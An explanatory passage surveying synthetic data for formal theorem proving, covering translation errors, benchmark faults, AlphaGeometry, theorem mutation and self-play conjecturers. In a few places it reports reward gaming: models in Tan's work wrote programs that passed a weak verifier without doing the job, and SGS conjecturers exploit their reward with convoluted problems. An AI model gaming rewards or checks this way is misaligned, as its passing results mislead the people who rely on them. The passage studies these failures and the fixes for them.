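NanoProof follows AlphaProof's recipe with a tiny fraction of its resources. Kripner and Straka trained a 1-billion-parameter network on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, and then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. They took 96,967 machine-translated statements from an existing public collection rather than translating any themselves.

The initial training took 16 hours on four Nvidia A100 processors, and expert iteration took 45 hours on four AMD MI250 accelerators. The finished system solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems within 16 attempts each. HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier system of similar design, had solved 41.0% with about 90 times as much computing.

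Kripner and Straka estimate NanoProof's total, including the final evaluation, at 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, about 63,000 times less than AlphaProof's. That ratio somewhat overstates NanoProof's efficiency, because AlphaProof's total includes translation and the long test-time runs. The ratio is still about 17,000 when only AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning is counted. These figures are rough conversions from hardware and running time.

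AlphaProof solved 96.3% of the same corrected test set with two chip-minutes per problem. It had three times as many parameters, 30 times as much initial text and about 800 times as many formal statements, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these explains the difference in results.

In a side experiment that is more informative about human data, Kripner and Straka added a training stage on 64 million tokens of Lean code from public repositories, which is probably more than the whole of Mathlib, and saw no improvement. They dropped the stage and published no detailed results, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that more Lean text does not automatically help, even for a small model that has seen little of it.

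NanoProof's checking software also had a loophole. An older version of the interface between the prover and Lean did not send every step to the kernel and accepted 12 false proofs of miniF2F problems. Kripner and Straka fixed the interface and now verify every finished proof separately in Lean.

### Why a wrong translation can still teach

AlphaProof's translator got 40% of the representative IMO problems wrong on its first attempt, yet training on its output worked because the checker verifies a proof against the formal statement, not the original problem. Suppose the translator had made a sign error in the earlier example and written x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x + 7i). This is false, since at x = 0 the left side is 49 and the right side is −49. A prover that finds this counterexample has learned a correct and useful piece of reasoning. If the translator had instead declared x to be a real number,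 the statement would be true but narrower than intended, and a proof of it would still be valid.

Some mistranslations waste effort. For example, a statement with contradictory hypotheses has a trivial proof, because anything follows from a contradiction. AlphaProof's scheduler soon gives such statements almost no weight, so they mainly waste the computing used to translate them and attempt them a few times. It would be more serious if the translator consistently failed on one subject, because the prover would then train on little of that subject's real content.

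### Why it misleads evaluation

An evaluation tests whether a system can solve the problem people posed, so the Lean statement must mean the same thing as the original problem. Lean can check only whether the statement is well formed. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a translating agent produced Lean statements that compiled for 87.2% of problems but passed a test of meaning for only 57.7%. Across eight systems, the gap between the two measures ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The language model that judged meaning agreed with human reviewers 91.5% of the time in an independent audit. Lean's error messages helped the agent more than any other tool, but nearly half of the resulting gain in compiled statements failed the test of meaning. An agent that revises a statement until Lean accepts it may change what the statement means.

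Errors of this kind also entered the tests used to measure progress. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared all 488 miniF2F problems with their Lean versions and found discrepancies in more than half. Sixteen Lean statements were impossible to prove. Many others were easier than the original problems, for instance because they supplied an answer that contestants had to find or left out part of the question.

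These errors distort scores in both directions. After Ospanov and colleagues corrected the 13 unprovable statements in the test half, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 8 of them. On 45 test problems that the benchmark had oversimplified, correction lowered Goedel-Prover-V2's score from 93% to 80% and the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2's from 82% to 60%.

Ospanov and colleagues also tested translation and proof together, as an Olympiad would require. One translator paired with Goedel-Prover-V2 produced accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems. The score fell to 49.2% when proofs of oversimplified problems earned no credit. It rose to 69.7% when the problems and their Lean versions were corrected to match. The models were the same for the last two scores, so the 20-point difference came from the test.

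Automatic grading can hide the problem. For a translator called Herald, a language-model judge reported 97% accuracy on miniF2F, while Lean experts found 66%. The two figures are not fully comparable because the translator had up to 128 tries at each problem, but the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled. Still, Ospanov and colleagues found that the judge often dismissed differences that changed a statement's meaning.

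Benchmarks other than miniF2F also have faults. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate of a fault. Because the variants overlap, the same fault may be counted several times. Many warnings concerned Lean's arithmetic conventions, such as 2 − 3 = 0 in the natural numbers and 2/0 = 0.

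Provers are good at exposing such faults. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes a correction of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, that found mistakes in 118 of its 371 entries. The correction combined human reading, searches for counterexamples, and a review of a prover's proofs, since a suspiciously easy proof often points to a missing condition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount a similar case in research mathematics. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, settled a Lean version of one of Paul Erdős's open problems. The version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, but nobody had noticed until Aristotle produced a trivial proof.

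### The same recipe for software

In software verification, a description of what a program should do replaces the mathematics problem, and a formal specification replaces the Lean statement. Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS, a pipeline that produces such material without expert labour. It starts from LeetCode, a public collection of programming exercises. A coding agent writes a solution in Rust, existing tools translate it into Lean, and the pipeline runs both versions on the same test inputs to confirm that they agree. Of 2,356 exercises, 2,045 passed every stage.

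Another agent then writes formal claims about each program, some meant to be true (for example, that the output always lies within certain bounds) and others meant to be false (for example, a bound that is off by one). This yielded 11,533 candidate claims. On a sample of 2,000, the system that had almost completed PutnamBench proved 52.7% within 30 minutes each. The sample could include deliberately false claims, so 100% may not have been possible. The proofs are also laborious because they must handle details that mathematicians ignore, such as whether a sum fits into a 32-bit number.

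Every proof or refutation can serve as a training reward, but Ganguly and colleagues have not yet trained a model on them. Tan did train models on a verifier's verdicts, and the weak Dafny specifications did more harm than a mistranslated theorem would. A prover given the wrong theorem still has to produce valid mathematics, but Tan's models wrote both the program and the proof, so they could earn the reward with a program that did not do the job. AEGIS avoids this by setting both the program and the claim before the prover starts. If the claim doesn't capture what users want from the software, it does little harm to the prover's training, but a proof of it gives no assurance that the software does what they want.

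### What people still supply

The loop produces proofs but depends on problems written by people. AlphaProof's 80 million statements all derive from about a million human-written problems, and 80 translations of one problem vary far less than 80 different problems. Researchers have tried to remove this dependence by generating theorems from rules, as AlphaGeometry does, or by training a model to invent conjectures.

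People also supply the definitions. The translator can state a problem easily only if Mathlib already has the concepts, and Mathlib lacked those needed for Olympiad geometry. Even when the concepts exist, the right formal statement can be hard to find. Experts failed to translate one of the 2024 combinatorics problems on the first day. In research mathematics, this work can take much longer. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to verify a recent theorem of Peter Scholze, in which a team of experts spent a month stating the key intermediate theorem in Lean.

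A model could write the missing definitions itself, but a mistake in a definition is worse than one in a single theorem because it changes the meaning of every statement that uses the definition. Researchers also know less about how often models get definitions right. According to *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, earlier work on faithful translation concentrated on Olympiad and undergraduate problems and did not measure whether definitions matched their sources. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof's problems draw on a fixed library of known concepts, whereas research mathematics continually adds new ones.

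## Generating theorems from the rules alone

In some parts of mathematics, a program can produce both problems and solutions from the rules of the subject. It can derive consequences from random assumptions, or choose an answer and compute a problem that fits it. It can also rewrite theorems from a library into new ones, a technique called mutation.

### Theorems from random diagrams

Olympiad geometry had almost no human proofs in Lean to learn from. AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), did not need them. It was the predecessor of the system that Google DeepMind used at the 2024 Olympiad. Its deduction engine is a conventional program with a fixed list of geometric rules and some algebra for combining angles, ratios and distances. Given a diagram, the engine applies its rules until nothing new follows.

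Suppose a program draws an acute triangle ABC and a point H such that BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. It also marks D, where line BH meets AC, E, where line CH meets AB, and M, the midpoint of AB. The engine can then deduce the following:

1. The angles BDC and BEC are right angles, so B, C, D and E lie on a circle.
2. The angles ADH and AEH are right angles, so A, D, H and E lie on another circle.
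3. Angles standing on the same arc are equal, so ∠HAC = ∠HED = ∠CBH.
4. In the right-angled triangle BDC, ∠CBH + ∠ACB = 90°. Therefore ∠HAC + ∠ACB = 90°, and AH is perpendicular to BC.

The program takes the last fact as its theorem and traces back the steps that led to it. The midpoint M played no part, so the program drops it. D and E did play a part, but the theorem can be stated without them: if BH ⊥ AC and CH ⊥ AB, then AH ⊥ BC. The program therefore moves D and E out of the premises and into the proof. They become auxiliary constructions, the extra points that a solver has to think of adding. In general, if P is the smallest set of premises that the proof needs and P_N the part of it needed to state the conclusion N, then

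$$\text{auxiliary constructions}=P\setminus P_N.$$

This step matters because the engine's rules only relate points that already exist. A person stuck on a geometry problem often adds a new point, but there are infinitely many to choose from. The traceback produces examples of useful additions, so no one has to supply them.

Trinh and colleagues drew nearly a billion random sets of premises and obtained over 100 million distinct theorems with proofs. About 9% of the proofs used auxiliary constructions. They trained a language model from scratch on all the proofs and then trained it further on those 9%. Given a problem, a deduction engine first deduces everything it can. If that does not solve the problem, the language model proposes a new point and the engine runs again.

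Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from Olympiads since 2000, none of which appeared among the synthetic theorems. The engine alone solved 14. It solved 15 with OpenAI's GPT-4 suggesting points to add, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the trained model. The score fell to 21 when they used only a fifth of the training data, and also when they kept all the data but let the search follow 8 candidate constructions at a time instead of 512. On this small test, a fivefold cut in data lowered the score about as much as a 64-fold cut in the width of the search.

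Random premises mostly have shallow consequences. Only about 50,000 of the 100 million synthetic proofs (0.05%) were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the test problems. The longest had 247 steps but only two auxiliary constructions. The generator is also limited to theorems its language can express. That language covered only 75% of the Olympiad's geometry problems, excluding the combinatorial ones that Trinh and colleagues had set aside, and it could not express geometric inequalities.

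Later systems generated more theorems and more kinds of theorems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* describes TongGeometry, which found 6.7 billion theorems that need auxiliary constructions. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) lists 17 ways to recognise theorems about moving points, such as the theorem that one point stays on a fixed line while another moves.

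Generating theorems from the rules alone is harder outside plane geometry. Wu and colleagues, whose Alchemy program mutates Mathlib theorems, considered building theorems from scratch in AlphaGeometry's style and concluded that doing so in Lean would take a lot of specialist knowledge and engineering. Plane geometry has a short list of rules that an engine can apply exhaustively in seconds, whereas Mathlib has hundreds of thousands of theorems that a proof might use.

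### Geometry programs that learn nothing

Programs with no neural network, and therefore no training data, have since matched AlphaGeometry on the same 30 problems. This makes AlphaGeometry a less clear case of synthetic data overcoming a shortage than it first appears.

One of the methods, Wu's method, is decades old and named after the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün. It turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points and checks whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had credited it with solving 10 problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method solved 15 when rerun on a laptop, all but one within five seconds. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of these 15.

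Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, kept AlphaGeometry's overall design but replaced the language model with a method that adds points at random. They also rewrote the deduction engine to run about 20 times faster. Their better version, HAGeo, instead computes the diagram's coordinates and looks for promising points, such as one where three lines happen to meet or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong because it assumed without proof that three points lie on a line.

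| Method | Trained network? | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| The same engine with hand-written rules for adding points | No | 18 |
| The same engine alongside Wu's method | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 (24 without the faulty proof) |
| Duan and colleagues' engine alone | No | 15 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine with random points | No | 25 |
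| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes | 30 |

For comparison, Sinha and colleagues put the average gold medallist at 25.9 problems.

Because the 30-problem test was small and Duan and colleagues judged most of its problems fairly easy, they collected 409 more, rated from 1 to 7 for difficulty. AlphaGeometry solved 43% of these, the random-point method 50% and HAGeo 64%. Of the 136 problems rated 4 or higher, AlphaGeometry and the random-point method each solved 15, and HAGeo solved 35.

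This comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGeometry. To fit the time limit, it followed only 16 candidate constructions at a time instead of 512. It also used its own slower engine, which timed out more easily and lacked the useful technique of treating two differently defined points as the same point. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the language model's suggestions are better than random ones. Testing that would require giving both kinds of suggestion to the same engine.

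It does show that reaching this level did not require 100 million synthetic proofs. A better engine and a few thousand random attempts did as well, so a shortage of geometry data was not the limiting factor on these problems. The training data probably made the search more efficient by directing a slow engine to better points. HAGeo did better than random points, which shows that good suggestions help, but its suggestions came from a few rules written by people who know geometry.

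AlphaGeometry 2's developers improved several things at once, so it does not settle the question. According to Duan and colleagues, it had a faster engine, several language models and more complex, better-balanced synthetic data. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives much of the credit to a search that shares discovered facts between parallel attempts. General-purpose models have since reduced the need for such specialised systems. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

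### Choosing the answer first

Some questions are hard to answer but easy to construct from their answers. Differentiating a formula is mechanical, while integrating one can take ingenuity. Guillaume Lample and François Charton exploited this in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019). Their program writes down a random function, differentiates it, and stores the derivative as the question and the original function as the answer. From x² sin x, for example, it gets

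$$\int \left(x^2\cos x+2x\sin x\right)dx = x^2\sin x .$$

The answer is certain to be correct, and no one has to know how to integrate. But the question is easier than it looks, because the two terms are exactly what the product rule leaves behind. A student is more likely to meet the shorter question

$$\int x^2\cos x\,dx = x^2\sin x+2x\cos x-2\sin x .$$

To generate this problem backwards, the program would have to choose all three terms of the answer with the right coefficients, so that everything but x² cos x cancels. That almost never happens by chance. Backward construction therefore yields long questions with short answers, and rarely short questions with long answers.

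Lample and Charton measured the effect by also generating problems forwards. They wrote down random functions, asked a conventional algebra program to integrate them, and kept the ones it could do. They then trained the same kind of network on each collection and tested it on unseen problems of both kinds:

| | Solved, forward problems | Solved, backward problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on forward problems | 96% | 17% |
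| Trained on backward problems | 28% | Nearly 100% |

The problem was the coverage of the training data, rather than its quantity or the network's capacity. Each network had seen tens of millions of examples, and when Lample and Charton trained the network on a mixture that also included problems made with integration by parts, it solved at least 94% of every kind. The same bias affects the paper's best-known result, that the network beat the commercial program Mathematica, because the comparison used backward problems, the kind the network had trained on.

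Backward construction is most useful for problems that have no general method of solution. In *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024), Alberto Alfarano, Charton and Amaury Hayat applied it to the stability of systems that change over time. A Lyapunov function acts like an energy, in that it is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and it never increases as the system moves. Finding one proves that the system is stable, but no one knows a general way to find them.

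The reverse direction is easy. Choose V = x² + y² as the energy, then choose motion that circles around the resting point, which leaves V unchanged, and add a pull towards the centre. One such system is

$$\dot x = y-x^3,\qquad \dot y=-x-y^3,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. The rate of change of V is then

$$\dot V = 2x\dot x+2y\dot y=-2x^4-2y^4\le 0 .$$

Each training example uses the system as the question and its Lyapunov function V as the answer. A network trained on a million such examples found Lyapunov functions for over 10% of randomly drawn polynomial systems, roughly ten times as many as existing software. Many of the random systems may be unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so the network's success rate on systems that have one is probably higher.

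The network did worse on a related set of problems that conventional software had solved, scoring 35%. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat then added 300 examples of that kind to the original million, and the score rose to 89%. Another million examples of the original kind would probably have helped far less.

### Rewriting known theorems

Mutation needs existing theorems to start from, but it works in any field those theorems cover. Alchemy made its 6 million variants of Mathlib theorems by replacing part of a statement with something equivalent, or by replacing an assumption with another that implies it.

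Mathlib has a theorem that (m + 2)ⁿ⁺¹ is greater than 1 for all natural numbers m and n, and another that a natural number is greater than 1 exactly when it is neither 0 nor 1. Alchemy combines them into a new theorem, that (m + 2)ⁿ⁺¹ is neither 0 nor 1. Its proof is the first theorem's proof followed by one line that makes the substitution. Lean accepts the new proof, but a prover that can already prove the first theorem can learn little from it.

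Some variants are more trivial than this. In one, Alchemy replaced the assumption "f is strictly increasing" with "f is strictly increasing if and only if True", which means the same thing.

The gains on held-out problems were correspondingly small. On miniF2F, for example, training on Alchemy's variants raised the number of problems solved from 83 to 89. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the variants teach different skills from the ones provers use on competition problems. Provers solve many of these problems in one or two lines with Lean's powerful automatic tactics, but the variants mostly teach substitution and how to apply a lemma directly.

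A language model can make bolder changes than a fixed program can. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, asked one to write five kinds of variant for each of about 800,000 statements with checked proofs. One of the easier problems in their collection concerns a rectangle whose sides differ by 9 and whose area is 360, and asks for a proof that its perimeter is 78. The five kinds of variant might look like this:

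- **Simplification:** the sides are 15 and 24, so the perimeter is 78.
- **Generalisation:** if the sides differ by d and the area is k, the perimeter is 2√(d² + 4k).
- **Lemma:** if a is positive and a(a + 9) = 360, then a = 15.
- **Proof step:** if the shorter side is 15, the longer one is 24.
- **Reformulation:** the two sides add up to 39.

The generalisation requires a new idea, that (a + b)² = (b − a)² + 4ab, while the reformulation requires only the original proof.

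Pythagoras-Prover then wrote one proof for each variant. To save computing power, Leang and colleagues checked only that each proof referred to the right statement, and did not run the proofs through Lean. When they later ran a sample of 2,000 through Lean, it accepted 87.8%, so about one in eight was faulty. The variants, together with checked proofs from an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, made up a training set of about 2 million examples.

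The model with 4 billion parameters solved 86.1% of miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts, up from 79.1%, and the one with 32 billion solved 89.8%, up from 84.0%. These gains, of 17 and 14 problems, are larger than Alchemy's, but they aren't due to mutation alone. The earlier scores date from before the reinforcement learning, which Leang and colleagues say helped modestly.

The smaller model also beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671 billion parameters and solved 82.4%. However, Leang and colleagues had used another strong prover, with 32 billion parameters, to write many of the original proofs, so the small model was partly learning from a larger one. It also had a more recent starting model. These two advantages weaken the evidence that good data can make up for a 167-fold difference in size.

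Leang and colleagues also applied similar mutations to the miniF2F test itself. They again found that some variants were almost identical to their sources, so they generated five variants of each problem and kept the two that differed most. Every prover they tried scored lower on the variants. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B lost 4.5 points, the smaller Pythagoras model lost 2.9, and the larger one lost 4.8. Training on mutated theorems had not made the larger Pythagoras model any less sensitive to mutation, although some of the variants may be harder than the originals.

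### Why a valid theorem may teach little

A checker confirms that a theorem is valid, but the theorem's usefulness for training depends on what the model has already learned and what it will later have to prove.

Training a language model raises the score of each correct next token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. The correction is therefore ninety times larger when p is 0.1 than when p is 0.99. Once a model has learned to make a routine substitution, another million proofs that use it will barely change the model.

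An instructive example contains something that the model does not yet know, can learn, and will need again. Unpredictability alone does not make an example instructive. In a randomly generated diagram, a model can't predict which points the program will draw next, but learning to guess them would not help it prove anything. Epiplexity is an attempt to formally measure learnable structure.

Alchemy's own experiments show how much repetition a large synthetic collection can contain. Its new proofs yielded millions of individual steps, but many of them applied the same lemma in the same way. Wu and colleagues kept one example for each lemma and each of the two kinds of change, which left about 60,000. They then trained a model on the different parts of the data and tested it on the harder set of held-out Mathlib theorems:

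| Synthetic data used | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| About 60,000 selected steps | 3.4 |
| Full text of the 6 million variants | 3.7 |
| Both | 4.7 |

The selected steps alone gave almost as large a gain as the whole collection. The true difference may be even smaller, because the model trained on the full collection also had extra training on Mathlib's original theorems. When Wu and colleagues added more steps of the same kind, the benefit soon levelled off. They concluded that further progress would depend on more varied tactics.

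Bulk data can still be useful, however. About 91 million of AlphaGeometry's training proofs have no auxiliary constructions, so they contain only steps that its engine can do unaided. When Trinh and colleagues trained the system on only the other 9 million, it solved 21 problems instead of 25. The routine proofs may have taught the model what the engine can deduce, which would help it judge which new points are worth adding.

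Other researchers try to filter out uninstructive theorems before training. *QDTSynth* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) generates new statements by applying tactics to old ones. The researchers found that an unguided search may declare the same lemma repeatedly, producing long proofs full of useless steps that are harmful to train on. Their program penalises repeated tactics and discards statements that resemble earlier ones. A language model then scores the remaining proofs for redundancy, clarity and relevance. Provers trained on the results did better on miniF2F than provers trained on the output of simpler searches, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the filtering from that of the improved search.

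Leang and colleagues also based some of their data on a prover's mistakes. They took about 259,000 problems on which proof attempts had failed with a clear error message, and had language models write simpler problems about the step that went wrong. If a proof failed at an inequality, for instance, the new problem would ask for a proof of that inequality. The prover's success rate was 79% on the new problems, compared with 28% on the original collection.

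Fixed rules for generating theorems don't adjust for such mistakes. AlphaGeometry's generator would produce the same mixture of diagrams for a weak prover as for a strong one, so as the prover improves, more of the diagrams are already familiar to it. A model that generates problems can instead be trained to produce ones that are difficult but not impossible for its solver.

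## Models that set their own problems

In expert iteration, a prover trains on its own successful proofs, so it learns nothing from a theorem it never proves. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes a model that had proved 11.4% of an version of LeanWorkbook, a large collection of machine-translated mathematics problems, written for the proof assistant Isabelle. The model then made 2.5 million attempts at the 79,000 statements it had not yet proved, and only 131 succeeded, about one in 19,000. Another round of expert iteration would have had almost nothing new to train on.

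Self-play is a way to get more successes. A conjecturer sets problems, a solver attempts them, and a checker judges the results. Often a single network is both conjecturer and solver. The conjecturer's training favours problems that the solver solves only some of the time, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves. AlphaProof's variants of a target problem serve the same purpose, but the model that writes them does not learn from the results.

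### The arithmetic of intermediate problems

Suppose a proof needs six ideas, and the solver has a one-in-ten chance of hitting on each. Its chance of finding all six in the same attempt is one in a million, so it will need a million attempts on average. Now suppose it has six problems of increasing difficulty, each of which needs one more idea than the last, and the sixth is the original theorem. If the solver learns each idea before moving on, every problem takes ten attempts on average:

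$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{-6}=1{,}000{,}000\qquad\text{but}\qquad 6\times\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{-1}=60 .$$

This calculation assumes that such intermediate problems exist and that learning carries over perfectly from one to the next. The advantage can remain even if learning is imperfect. If the solver recalled each earlier idea only half the time, the sixth problem would take 320 attempts, and all six would take 630 in total.

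The compute needed to find useful problems could matter far more. Suppose that only one proposed problem in 1,000 is a useful step, that nobody can tell which one, and that the solver needs 100 successes to learn from a problem. Each proposed problem then takes 1,000 attempts, so learning from six useful ones takes six million. Attempting the theorem directly would take fewer attempts. Self-play therefore depends on how well the conjecturer chooses problems.

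### Rewarding the conjecturer

*CompassPlay* (2026), a paper on how to train conjecturers, describes a common rule. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts at a problem, the conjecturer's reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the solver gets eight attempts, a problem it solves once earns 0.875, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. A problem it never solves earns nothing, because the statement may be false. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that success rates can measure difficulty only where answers can be checked, and that difficulty remains ill-defined in open-ended tasks.

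The rule measures how hard a problem is for the solver, but not whether solving it helps with anything else. A conjecturer can make an easy problem hard by adding irrelevant complications, and much later work on self-play tries to prevent this.

### Learning from the axioms alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Minimo, a system that starts without human text, problems or proofs. Its network begins with random parameters and receives only the axioms of one subject (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory).

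A random network would write gibberish on its own, so at each step Minimo's software lists the symbols that could come next in a well-formed conjecture, and the network chooses one. A tree search guided by the same network then looks for a proof. In the early rounds, it finds one for only 10–20% of the conjectures.

Minimo also gets training data from failed searches. While looking for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0, for example, the search may prove that 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo stores this as a new theorem with its proof, a technique called hindsight relabelling. A single search can yield hundreds of true statements. When Poesia and colleagues switched the technique off, the conjecturer converged on easy statements and did not progress to harder ones.

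Minimo ran for five rounds of 200 conjectures in each subject. In group theory, the average proof grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. Minimo also got better at proving theorems written by people, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable.

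Minimo thus learned some elementary mathematics without human examples, but its harder conjectures were mostly just longer. An early conjecture in group theory was e = e, where e is the identity element. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was

$$\text{if } e=(g^{-1})^2,\ \text{then } e^2=e\,(e\,(e\,(g^{-1})^2)).$$

Multiplying by e changes nothing, so both sides equal e. Poesia and colleagues attribute this drift to Minimo's fixed library. The system can't save a theorem for later use or introduce a definition, so every proof starts from the axioms, and a proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them.

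### Conjectures in Lean and Isabelle

Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) starts from a pretrained language model. Before self-play begins, the model is trained to write related theorems, using examples from human-written libraries. Each example contains two theorems from the same file whose proofs use the same lemma. Given the lemma and the earlier theorem, the model learns to write the later one.

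During self-play, the model receives a theorem it has proved, along with the proof and a lemma used in it, and writes a new conjecture. Given the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, STP proposed that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive whole number n, which is harder but can also be proved by expanding the power. STP produced a less sensible conjecture from the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, proposing that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. The remainder is always 0, so the conjecture is true but weaker than the original theorem.

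The solver makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. The conjecturer then trains only on conjectures that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, and only if the proof uses the given lemma. Dong and Ma also discard the 20% of these with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement, since a long statement with a short proof is often artificially complicated. They weight the rest to resemble the problems still unsolved, which keeps the conjectures from narrowing to one topic.

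Over 48 rounds in Lean, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook's 89,000 statements, while the previous best result, from expert iteration, was 13.2%. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that only 7 were provable. If the sample is typical, about 54% of the collection is provable, and STP proved roughly half of the provable statements.

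The previous best result came from a different model, so an experiment in Isabelle is more informative. Dong and Ma took two checkpoints from STP's training and continued from each with STP, expert iteration, and repeated sampling without further training. From both checkpoints, STP proved more of the collection than the other two methods did. Since all three methods had the same starting model, human problems and number of proof attempts, this is good evidence that the conjectures themselves helped. The conjectures also gave the solver far more to learn from. It proved at least 47% of them, at a stage when only one in 19,000 attempts at the unproved human problems succeeded.

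### A guide for the conjecturer

Long self-play runs often stop making progress. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that the conjecturer learns to exploit its reward by writing needlessly complicated problems. Their algorithm, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a guide, a model that judges whether a problem is worth setting. The solver, conjecturer and guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained extensively on Lean.

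Bailey and colleagues selected 3,323 target problems from a large machine-translated collection. They removed problems that other provers found easy or could disprove, and then those that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged unprovable. Each round of SGS has four steps:

1. For every target the solver has never solved, the conjecturer writes one related but simpler problem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
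3. The guide scores the new problems for relevance and simplicity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts, and the conjecturer trains on its own problems in proportion to their reward.

The reward multiplies a difficulty score by the guide's score:

$$R=(1-s)\times\big[\text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big].$$

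Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds, if the solve rate is in the top 30% for the round, or if complexity is 3 or more.

Suppose the solver proves a new problem in two of its eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. The difficulty score is 0.75, and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A convoluted problem that the solver proves only once has a higher difficulty score, 0.875, but its reward is zero because its complexity score is 3.

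The guide does not learn during self-play. Bailey and colleagues watched a long trial run, looked for flaws in the problems, and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them. SGS therefore uses human judgement about what makes a good problem, although it needs no human proofs of its targets.

To compare methods over long runs, they fitted a curve to the share of targets solved at least once:

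$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here C is the number of proof attempts so far, R₀ is the initial share, and A is the limit that the curve approaches. The curve is halfway from R₀ to A when C equals C_mid, and B controls how fast it rises. If B were 1, the solver would cover 90% of the distance from R₀ to A after 9 × C_mid attempts and 99% after 99 × C_mid, so the last few problems would take a very large number of attempts.

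The fitted limit for SGS is 67.1%. Bailey and colleagues report that this is 7% higher than the limit for the best reinforcement learning method they tried that had no conjecturer. They probably mean percentage points, because that method had solved 1,977 targets, or 59.5%, by the end of its run. When they refitted the SGS curve to random halves of its data, the limit typically moved by about 1.1%, so uncertainty in the fit does not explain the gap. SGS also solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never solved, although SGS had 8 million attempts and plain reinforcement learning had 4 million.

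After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each (pass@4). But the small model made about 1,600 attempts at each target over 200 rounds and trained on its successes, while the large model did no such training. The result shows that computing power spent on self-play can make up for a model's much smaller size on a fixed list of problems, but not that the small model is better at mathematics in general.

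### How the problems degenerate

Bailey and colleagues also changed parts of SGS to find out which ones mattered:

| Change | Targets solved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | Fewer than full SGS (fitted limit 65.5%) | Problems became long and convoluted |
| Conjecturer not trained, and no guide | Fewer still, but more than plain reinforcement learning | The solver soon mastered the conjecturer's range of problems |
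| Conjecturer not shown the targets, and no guide | No more than plain reinforcement learning | Problems were difficult but irrelevant |
| Different learning rule for the solver | No more than the same rule without self-play | The solver's attempts lost variety |

Without the guide, the conjecturer produced many more problems suitable for training. This gave the solver more checked data, but the data was of lower quality and the solver solved fewer targets. Over 80% of the problems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions.

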